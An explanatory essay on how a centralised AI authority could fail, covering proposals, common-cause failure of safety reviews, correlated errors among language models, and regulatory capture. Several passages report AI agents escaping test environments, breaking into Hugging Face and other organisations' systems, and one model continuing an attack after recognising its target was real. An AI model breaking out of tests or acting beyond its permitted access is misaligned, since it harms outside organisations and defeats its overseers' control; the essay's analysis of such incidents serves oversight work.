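# How a Centralised AI Authority Could Fail: Capture, Suppressed Alternatives and Official Error

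## What would a centralised AI authority be, and why is one proposed?

A centralised AI authority is a single national or international body that holds the most dangerous AI capabilities, decides for everyone what is safe, or both. No such body exists, but researchers and officials have proposed various forms of it, mostly because they think AI systems could soon be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and doubt that developers will handle them carefully when many are competing. Critics worry that an interest group might capture the body, that its officials might shut out rival ideas about safety or turn a mistaken one into policy, and that whoever controls it might use its powers for something other than protection.

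The systems at issue are large neural networks, called models. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips and gradually adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, takes many thousands of advanced chips, but the finished weights are only a file. A thief who copies the file has the model, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

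Developers and outside testers run evaluations to find out what a model can do. They set it tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and score the results. Some evaluations look for misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped an OpenAI test and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nobody knows how hard it will be to prevent misalignment in much more capable systems. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic, one of the leading developers, as placing the difficulty anywhere "from very easy to impossible". The paper adds that the science of evaluation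 is still young and that new abilities can surprise even the people who build the models. An authority on AI safety would therefore have to rule on questions that experts have not settled.

### Three functions and three arrangements

A centralised AI authority might do any of three jobs. It might train models with dangerous capabilities or guard their weights. It might set safety rules and judge whether models meet them. Or it might enforce rules by fining companies, blocking releases or stopping training runs.

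A draft bill that Anthropic has put to Congress would divide these jobs among different bodies. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a report by Politico, companies would go on building the models, and independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge how dangerous they are. Only that department could ask for a model to be halted, and only federal judges in Washington could order it. But the companies might end up paying the evaluators' salaries, so the separation could be weaker than it looks.

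In a single project, only one organisation may train the most capable models. That organisation could be a government department, a company under contract or a consortium of states, and a separate agency could still write the rules it follows. Under a single regulator, many developers stay in business, but one body decides what they may all do. A merged body trains the frontier models, judges whether they are safe and stops everyone else from building their own.

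The merged body is the hardest to defend. If an outside regulator oversees a single project, someone other than its builders decides whether it may continue. When one regulator oversees many developers, the companies have the means and motive to contest a bad ruling, and they can test it against their own models. A merged body has neither check unless its founders build one in.

A centralised authority may also come about without anyone choosing it. A project stays the sole one only while somebody keeps others from training models, so it needs a means of enforcement. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the US government might not need a licensing law for this. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the President control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could use those powers to claim so much computing hardware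 that nobody else could train a frontier model, while leaving the AI companies in private hands. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Writers use "centralised" for different arrangements. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, reserve it for a single project, in which one organisation does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. On their usage, a world with five developers and a strict regulator that approves each new training run is not centralised. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, would call that world centralised if the regulator were global. They mean that one umbrella body governs an issue, whoever builds the technology, and they treat centralisation as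 a matter of degree. World trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), is near the centralised end of their scale, while environmental protection, with its hundreds of overlapping agreements, is far from that end.

Evidence about one arrangement does not automatically apply to another. The history of the WTO helps show what a strong regulator can do, but it is barely relevant to a laboratory without rivals. Fear of one organisation having sole control of an extremely powerful technology is a reason to oppose a single project, but not a licensing office that owns no models. Anyone arguing for or against centralising AI therefore has to say which arrangement they mean.

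### The main proposals

The best-known call for a single national project came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can. The Commission's aim of winning a race is in tension with the hope of many other supporters that a single project would end one. Hastings-Woodhouse, who quotes the Commission, works out what safeguards a project under direct US government control would need, but takes no position on whether there should be one.

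A coalition of states could run the project instead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would lead the project and make day-to-day decisions, other member countries would have real influence over a small number of important decisions, and non-member countries would share in the benefits. Forethought argues that this plan looks unusually feasible compared with other possible international projects, and that it would carry less risk of catastrophe than a project run by the United States alone. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

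Another route is a treaty that stops frontier training. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work anywhere. They expect it to lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until the field had good reason to be confident it could continue safely, which might take decades. A variant of the treaty would let one internationally monitored project continue and ban frontier training everywhere else. This is close to the usual proposal for an international project, which Forethought says generally requires all frontier development to happen inside the project. One of Forethought's research notes argues for a narrower ban that would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leave useful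 ones such as forecasting open to everybody, if that is technically possible.

The clearest current example of a single regulator is in a US bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders. As described in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to suspend work on advanced models until regulators had set safety requirements. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. Violators could face up to 20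 years in prison. The department would write rules and review models, while private companies would still build them.

### The reasons behind them

The hope that centralisation would reduce racing applies most directly to a single project. A developer that spends six extra months on testing may lose customers or a strategic lead to one that does not. If only one project may train frontier models, it has no competitors within the territory where the ban holds, but it could still race against projects elsewhere. Barnett and Scher list racing between companies as a drawback of today's light regulation and an arms race as a drawback of a US national project, whose risk of war they rate as high. Only an arrangement that included the main rival states would ease the pressure between them.

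Theft is a separate worry, because a rival that steals the weights gets the result of the training without the expense, and any lead over it disappears at once. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without government help. One guarded site with one vetted staff is also easier to defend than ten. The RAND finding supports government help with security, but it does not by itself show that there should be only one project, because a government could help several companies at once.

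Fewer holders of dangerous models would also mean fewer people who could cause a catastrophe with one. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a US national project and high under light regulation, where they expect developers to release highly capable models openly and malicious actors to use them for biological weapons. But keeping a model away from terrorists does not make it pursue the aims its developers intended, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control to misaligned AI as high in both cases. All these ratings are judgements, since nobody has a way to measure such risks.

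Barnett and Scher put great weight on the power to stop AI development. A company that finds evidence that its next model would be dangerous can pause, but its competitors can carry on unless a body with authority over all of them stops them too. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the leaders of a national project should keep the option of abandoning it, because losing control of AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible and people may not get to learn by trial and error. Forethought has sketched a more modest mechanism, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and would convene other governments to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure that enforcement would work.

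The power to stop AI development is part of enforcement. A regulator could hold that power without training models, so the need for it is a weaker argument for a single project than supporters sometimes suppose. A project that halts its own work does not stop others unless it or a partner can also enforce a halt.

Cihon and colleagues give further reasons to centralise AI governance. Scattered authority can produce contradictory policies. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on an amendment. A strong central body can lead others to avoid such conflicts, as when negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching WTO rules. Centralisation would also save resources, because separate bodies must each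 hire scarce machine-learning experts and poorer countries cannot afford to send people to every forum. But the researchers also point out that large institutions are slow and brittle, and they conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

### How things stand in December 2026

The European Commission has come closest to being a single regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases it can also order a recall, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).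 The Commission does not build frontier models itself.

The Commission has few staff for the task. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The Commission also depends on the companies for much of its information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 6 November the office put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO, that the companies do report incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

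Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say formal proceedings against both companies may follow in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The escapes happened during testing, and the AI Act has exemptions for research, but the sources think the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That would be an early test of how far the Commission's authority extends into a developer's own laboratory.

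The United States has no equivalent. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force coordinates federal agencies' work and reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its announced duties do not include approving or stopping models. It will not do AI research either, and has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect US AI from foreign actors and fraudsters (Novak, *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*), so federal responsibility has become more dispersed since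 October.

The companies' commitments to the US government are largely voluntary. At the end of September, six of them signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor its models' safety. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The companies will in effect check themselves, using auditors they choose. A federal framework for reviewing advanced models, which officials completed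 by August, is also voluntary, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Congress may try to change this. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Sanders intends to revive his bill when the new Congress convenes in January. Trump, who has called demands for AI regulation a hoax, could still veto the bill. The report of his Super Intelligence Force is due around 1 February 2027.

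## Does concentration in one body make safeguards fail together?

Concentrating AI development has different effects from concentrating the checks on it. When any one of several reviewers can stop a model's release, a dangerous flaw reaches the public only if they all miss it, so adding reviewers makes a disaster less likely. But if several developers are each training a model that could cause a catastrophe, one failure is enough, so adding developers raises the risk. Much of the case for a single project rests on having fewer developers, while much of the case against it rests on having fewer independent checks, and both arguments can be sound.

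### Reviewers, developers and shared causes

Suppose each reviewer misses a fatal flaw 10% of the time. If three reviewers make mistakes independently, meaning that one missing the flaw doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1%. The two extra reviewers cut the risk a hundredfold. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured such error rates for people who review frontier models.

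The hundredfold gain also depends on each reviewer having a veto. If two of the three must object before the project stops, a flaw gets through whenever at least two miss it, which happens 2.8% of the time. If a director can overrule all three, the director's judgement matters more than theirs.

Engineers have long known that backups often fail together. A nuclear plant may have three cooling pumps so it can survive losing one, but a flood in the pump room stops all three. When one cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975. Analysts look for anything the backups share, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a location.

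The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of the damage. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group, while the rest happen independently. If each of n reviewers misses a flaw with probability q, the chance that all of them miss it is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If 20% of each reviewer's failures have a shared cause, the chance that all three reviewers fail together is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%. Using three reviewers instead of one therefore cuts the risk about fivefold, rather than the hundredfold expected if their failures were independent. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth reviewer would lower it only to 2.00%. Halving the shared fraction to 10% would lower it to about 1.07%. Once there are a few reviewers, making them less alike reduces the risk more than adding another.

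The beta-factor model is crude. According to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide to reliability software, it ignores every case between a single failure and the failure of the whole group. But a shared weakness might make two reviewers miss a flaw that the third catches. If half of the shared failures affected only pairs, all three reviewers would miss the flaw about 1.2% of the time, so 2.05% is a pessimistic estimate for a given proportion of shared failures. The bigger problem is that nobody knows what that proportion is for AI reviewers.

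If three independent developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all three avoid one is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 27.1%. For n independent developers who each have a probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten developers at 10% each, it is 65%.

Shared causes reduce this risk. If developers tend to fail in the same circumstances, there are fewer circumstances in which any of them fails. The same change that weakens a group of reviewers therefore makes a group of developers less likely to produce a catastrophe:

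| Share of failures with a common cause (illustrative) | All three reviewers miss the flaw | At least one of three developers causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 23.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If all failures have a common cause, the risk is the same with three reviewers or three developers as with one. Failing together is an advantage for developers only if one catastrophe does so much harm that a second would add nothing. For lesser accidents, the expected number is about 0.3 whether they happen together or separately. The 27.1% figure assumes that each of three rivals is as careful as a lone developer, which supporters and critics of centralising dispute. It also leaves out the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic of several actors to go ahead when the others would hold back.

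Governments can choose the number of developers and the number of checkers separately. A single project with several outside reviewers would have one potential source of catastrophe and several chances to catch a flaw, whereas a body that both develops and checks AI would have only its own staff to catch one. If one regulator oversees many developers, a flaw that its tests miss gets through at every company unless the companies catch it themselves.

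### What one body's safeguards have in common

A large authority could set up separate teams to test models, guard their weights and watch how they behave in use, but the teams would have the same leadership and budget. A director determined to meet a deadline can overrule all of them, and staff who depend on that director for promotion will know which findings are welcome. A budget cut could weaken testing, security and monitoring in the same year.

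The teams would probably also share a threat model, an account of which harms to expect and how they might come about. Officials who thought theft was the main danger would hire guards, vet staff and design tests with thieves in mind. Those precautions could all work and still miss a misaligned model. Similarly, if the teams share a test that cannot detect a dangerous ability, the second team to run it will get the same reassuring result as the first, and their agreement may make officials overconfident.

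Errors can also spread less obviously, through staff and data. A project that handles state secrets can hire only from the small group of experts who pass vetting, many of whom will have trained in the same places. If every team relies on the same incident records, none of their analyses will include an event those records omit. Secrecy keeps out the academics, journalists and rival developers who might have found these errors, though it does not create them.

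Safeguards that use different technical methods can still fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checks seven techniques for making AI behave as intended against seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that making AI safe reduces its performance more than developers are willing to accept. Another is a sudden jump in capability, which could defeat methods that worked on weaker systems. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though they also found notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and rests on judgements about circumstances that nobody has yet observed.

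Dung and Mai give an extreme example in which ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincided, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than relying on one technique with a 1% failure rate. They therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the rest. They also see value in keeping some methods in reserve, in case the usual ones stop working.

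Separate organisations can also share most of these things. They hire graduates of the same universities, read the same research and buy from the same suppliers. Only a common director and budget come automatically with a single body, and even separate bodies may answer to the same minister. Splitting an authority in two would therefore reduce the risk of common failure, but nobody could tell by how much from an organisation chart.

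### How independent are people who work apart?

In the 1980s some software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task, a computer runs all of them, and the majority answer is used. The expected gain depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

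Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their output with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million.

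Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The paper's statistical test implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence.

Of the 18,962 failures in the paper's tables, 3,756 came on tests that at least one other program also failed. That is about a fifth, the same as the shared fraction in the example with three reviewers, but the two are only loosely comparable because most of the coincidences involved two or three of the 27 programs, whereas the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes the whole group fail.

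Around half of the faults turned up in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others, not because of the specification.

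The experiment used student programmers and short programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other tasks. They concluded only that writing several versions might improve reliability less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later argued that minor differences in how programmers worked would do little to reduce faults of this kind.

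If the same is true of people who review AI systems, moving them into separate agencies would achieve little as long as they used the same methods on the same difficult questions. Agencies with different training, evidence and theories of what could go wrong would be more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Language models offer a larger test of independence, because hundreds of them can answer the same questions. The results are also directly relevant to safety reviews, since researchers often use one model to grade another's output. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, the grader will approve answers it should reject.

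In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 349 models that each answered 12,032 questions, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. That is worrying for an authority that would rely on the best models available.

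Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some are closer to the truth. But this matters little for safety review, because if every model makes the same mistake, none of them will catch it, whatever made it plausible.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some agreement was reasonable, since some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. An applicant got no interviews only if every firm rejected them, just as a safety review may fail to prevent a disaster only if every check fails. Assuming that the checks are independent can greatly underestimate that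 risk.

Later studies found similar problems in newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed on the same 3.3% of questions in one set. A standard statistical model, using the average correlation between pairs of models, predicted 0.11%. On a harder set, the shared failure rate was 3.0%, while the prediction was 0.5%. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each provider. These results rest on few shared failures, 16 questions in one set and six in the other, but they suggest that comparing reviewers in pairs could lead to badly underestimating the chance that all of them fail.

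Majority voting may not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of questions. A rule that let any one model raise an objection would have lost far fewer correct answers, but it would also have produced many false alarms.

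Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges, found that model family (the line of related models a model belongs to) was not a consistent source of diversity. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tried an auditor from a different family and found that it shared no fewer errors with the original judge. Pairing a "reluctant" model with a "decisive" one did help in that experiment, but the paper tested only six arrangements and two judges and does not present this as a general law.

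Some pairs of models seem to be independent, at least on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks (r = 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A cluster of other models in the study had an average correlation of 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which used 568 forecasting questions, the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The two studies used different tasks and measures of error, so they do not contradict each other. A regulator therefore could not test two models for independence once and then assume that it holds for every task.

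Imperfect diversity is still useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from roughly 387 to 131. It also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as independence would predict, and that the gain depended heavily on which models they combined. These studies involve exam questions, forecasts and short programs, which are much easier to score than judgements about whether a frontier model is safe. They support the general point that reviewers share errors, but they cannot be used to set the value of β for an AI authority.

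### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026 four competing AI developers found that the same error had undermined their safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used Irregular, an Israeli security company, to measure how well their models could hack. The tests were supposed to run in a closed simulation, but according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular had set up its isolation controls incorrectly, so the models could reach the internet. Models from all four companies got into outside systems.

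Anthropic was the first of the four to report it, and its cases involved Irregular. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from within Irregular's test environment or while interacting with it. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false.

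OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on 4 August, and Meta did the same a day later. A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems during tests in May. Irregular then said that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

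Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, linked by an unintended internet connection. Constantin argues that four independent breakouts would have been evidence about the models' capability, whereas one badly configured test environment is evidence about the management of a supplier. That is a fair reading of the shared cause, but the models did not all react to it in the same way. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google says that its model stopped in all three cases. One of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real.

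The breach of Hugging Face in July began differently, when a previously unknown software vulnerability let the agents escape a test that OpenAI was running itself. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating that escape and the Irregular cases as one story. It also points out that a developer can depend heavily on an evaluator's infrastructure without being able to inspect it.

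A government evaluator can create a similar dependence. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during its own hacking tests, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic then took unauthorised actions outside the test range. OpenAI said the institute had not explicitly told the models how they could and could not use the internet, and that this may have contributed. OpenAI's model accounted for two of the 19 events. The institute is a public body with no models of its own to sell, but the way it ran its tests affected two competitors at once.

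The Irregular cases also show how two layers of protection can fail together. Anthropic lists several precautions that it or Irregular could have taken, including checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. Neither company caught the problem for about three months. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a long run, and that test logs naturally contain a lot of hostile activity. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in November that human error and time pressure were to blame. Another set of monitors would have had the same enormous logs to check and would have held the same false belief that the environment was sealed.

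But having several developers helped expose the error. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, identified all three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. If one project had done all the testing, no rival's disclosure would have prompted it to look, and no other company would have had separate logs.

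Not everyone disclosed the error promptly once it was found. Google learned of its case in late July, but the public heard about it only in September. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August Irregular would not say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A regulator with power over all four developers could have demanded the information at once. Having several separate organisations helped in noticing the problem, but a central one might have been better at disclosing it.

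Since then OpenAI has added more outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. Dividing the work this way covers more problems, but it does not give OpenAI four chances to catch each one. Anthropic is also turning to one of the same assessors. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company is planning an independent review of its incidents by METR, so a weakness in METR's methods could affect the outside assessment of both companies.

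## How could such an authority be captured?

Shared tests and suppliers can make an authority's checks fail by accident. Someone who would gain from the failure can also cause it deliberately by steering the authority towards their own interest, which political scientists and economists call capture. Critics often use the word for any decision that pleases an industry, so it needs a stricter definition before we can judge how likely it is for an AI authority.

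### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A licensing rule, for example, can keep new competitors out. Stigler also thought researchers could infer a rule's real purpose from who gains and who loses by it.

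Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject inferring capture from who benefits, because every regulation makes somebody better off. By their definition, an industry has captured regulation when it deliberately shifts the rules or their application, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own.

To prove capture, a researcher must first define the public interest in terms that someone else could show to be wrong. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

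Few accusations of capture are backed by strong evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to get the federal railway regulator abolished, predicting that the older it got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

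They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rules or replaced the agency. An AI authority that approved some models too quickly but still stopped the most dangerous ones would be weakly captured, and abolishing it could do more harm than the capture did.

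The legal scholar Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, describes "cultural capture", which has the same results as ordinary capture but involves no corruption. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Kwak says it works because regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak argues that before the 2008 financial crisis the financial sector won regulators over partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public.

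Cultural capture is difficult to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them and that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. He also finds it hard to tell cultural capture from ideology, since a regulator may simply believe that light regulation works.

Honest error can also look like capture. An authority might approve a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger or because the developer hid it. Neither is capture unless the developer had also worked to weaken the authority's judgement.

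If an elected government openly decides that it wants lighter regulation, an agency that carries out that decision is doing its job, even if companies profit. To distinguish this from capture, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could look for the public interest in laws that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency then looks captured if it departs from its law to suit an industry. But lobbyists can influence the law too, and researchers could measure an international authority only against a treaty, which a few powerful states might have written to suit themselves.

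### Who might capture it?

The regulated companies have the most obvious motive to capture the authority, and their expertise is their best means of doing it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. Officials who realise how little they know ask the companies for advice, and the companies have a stake in the answer.

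Companies would want different things from an authority. A leading developer might welcome expensive requirements that smaller rivals could not meet, while a smaller one might want no requirements at all. In a single project, the company with the contract would also have bargaining power, because a government that has shut down every other developer cannot easily threaten to hire a different one.

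A head of government could capture the authority through appointments. A president who can choose and dismiss the director may never need to give an improper order, because the director will know what the president wants. The US Super Intelligence Force has this kind of short line of command, reporting to President Trump and his chief of staff. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces Trump's announcement, which tasks the force with keeping America in the lead as well as protecting the public. The force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

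Since the task force only coordinates and advises, this is ordinary political direction. The same line of command would be more dangerous in a body that could license or stop models, because a president could capture that body and use it to spare a friendly company or punish a hostile one. Using the authority's own models to stay in office would be a power grab rather than capture.

A faction inside the authority could get its way by controlling information. In a merged body, the department that trains the models would probably have the largest budget and the engineers who understood the models best. If those engineers also chose which test results reached the director, they could make a delay look unnecessary without lying. Security officials could do something similar by classifying awkward evidence.

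The safety staff could also be such a faction. Carpenter and Moss accept that groups other than industry can capture regulation, including activists who value safety more than the public does. Safety researchers who exaggerated a risk to win staff and money for their department would steer the authority towards their own interest.

The last group that could capture the authority is a professional community whose members work in both the authority and the AI industry. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of regulatory markets for AI, notes that people qualified to work in an industry often have the qualifications and contacts to join its regulator. This can lead to groupthink about the risks. An evaluator who hopes to join a leading laboratory has a reason not to offend it, and one who trained alongside its researchers may share their assumptions without noticing.

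A community like this may have no plan, so it fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture poorly. If its members sincerely share a mistaken view, the problem is error rather than capture. It comes closer to capture once they use their position to protect their jobs, grants or standing. The community could keep critics out whether it believes AI is very dangerous or fairly safe.

### What experts said in 2024

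Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts how companies were influencing US policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The experts included a congressional staffer and a former one, academics and people from think tanks, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts most often named these channels of influence:

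| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it can involve |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would hand China victory in an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories and giving them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data, or publicising only good uses of AI |
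| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Presenting engineers as the only people who understand the risks |
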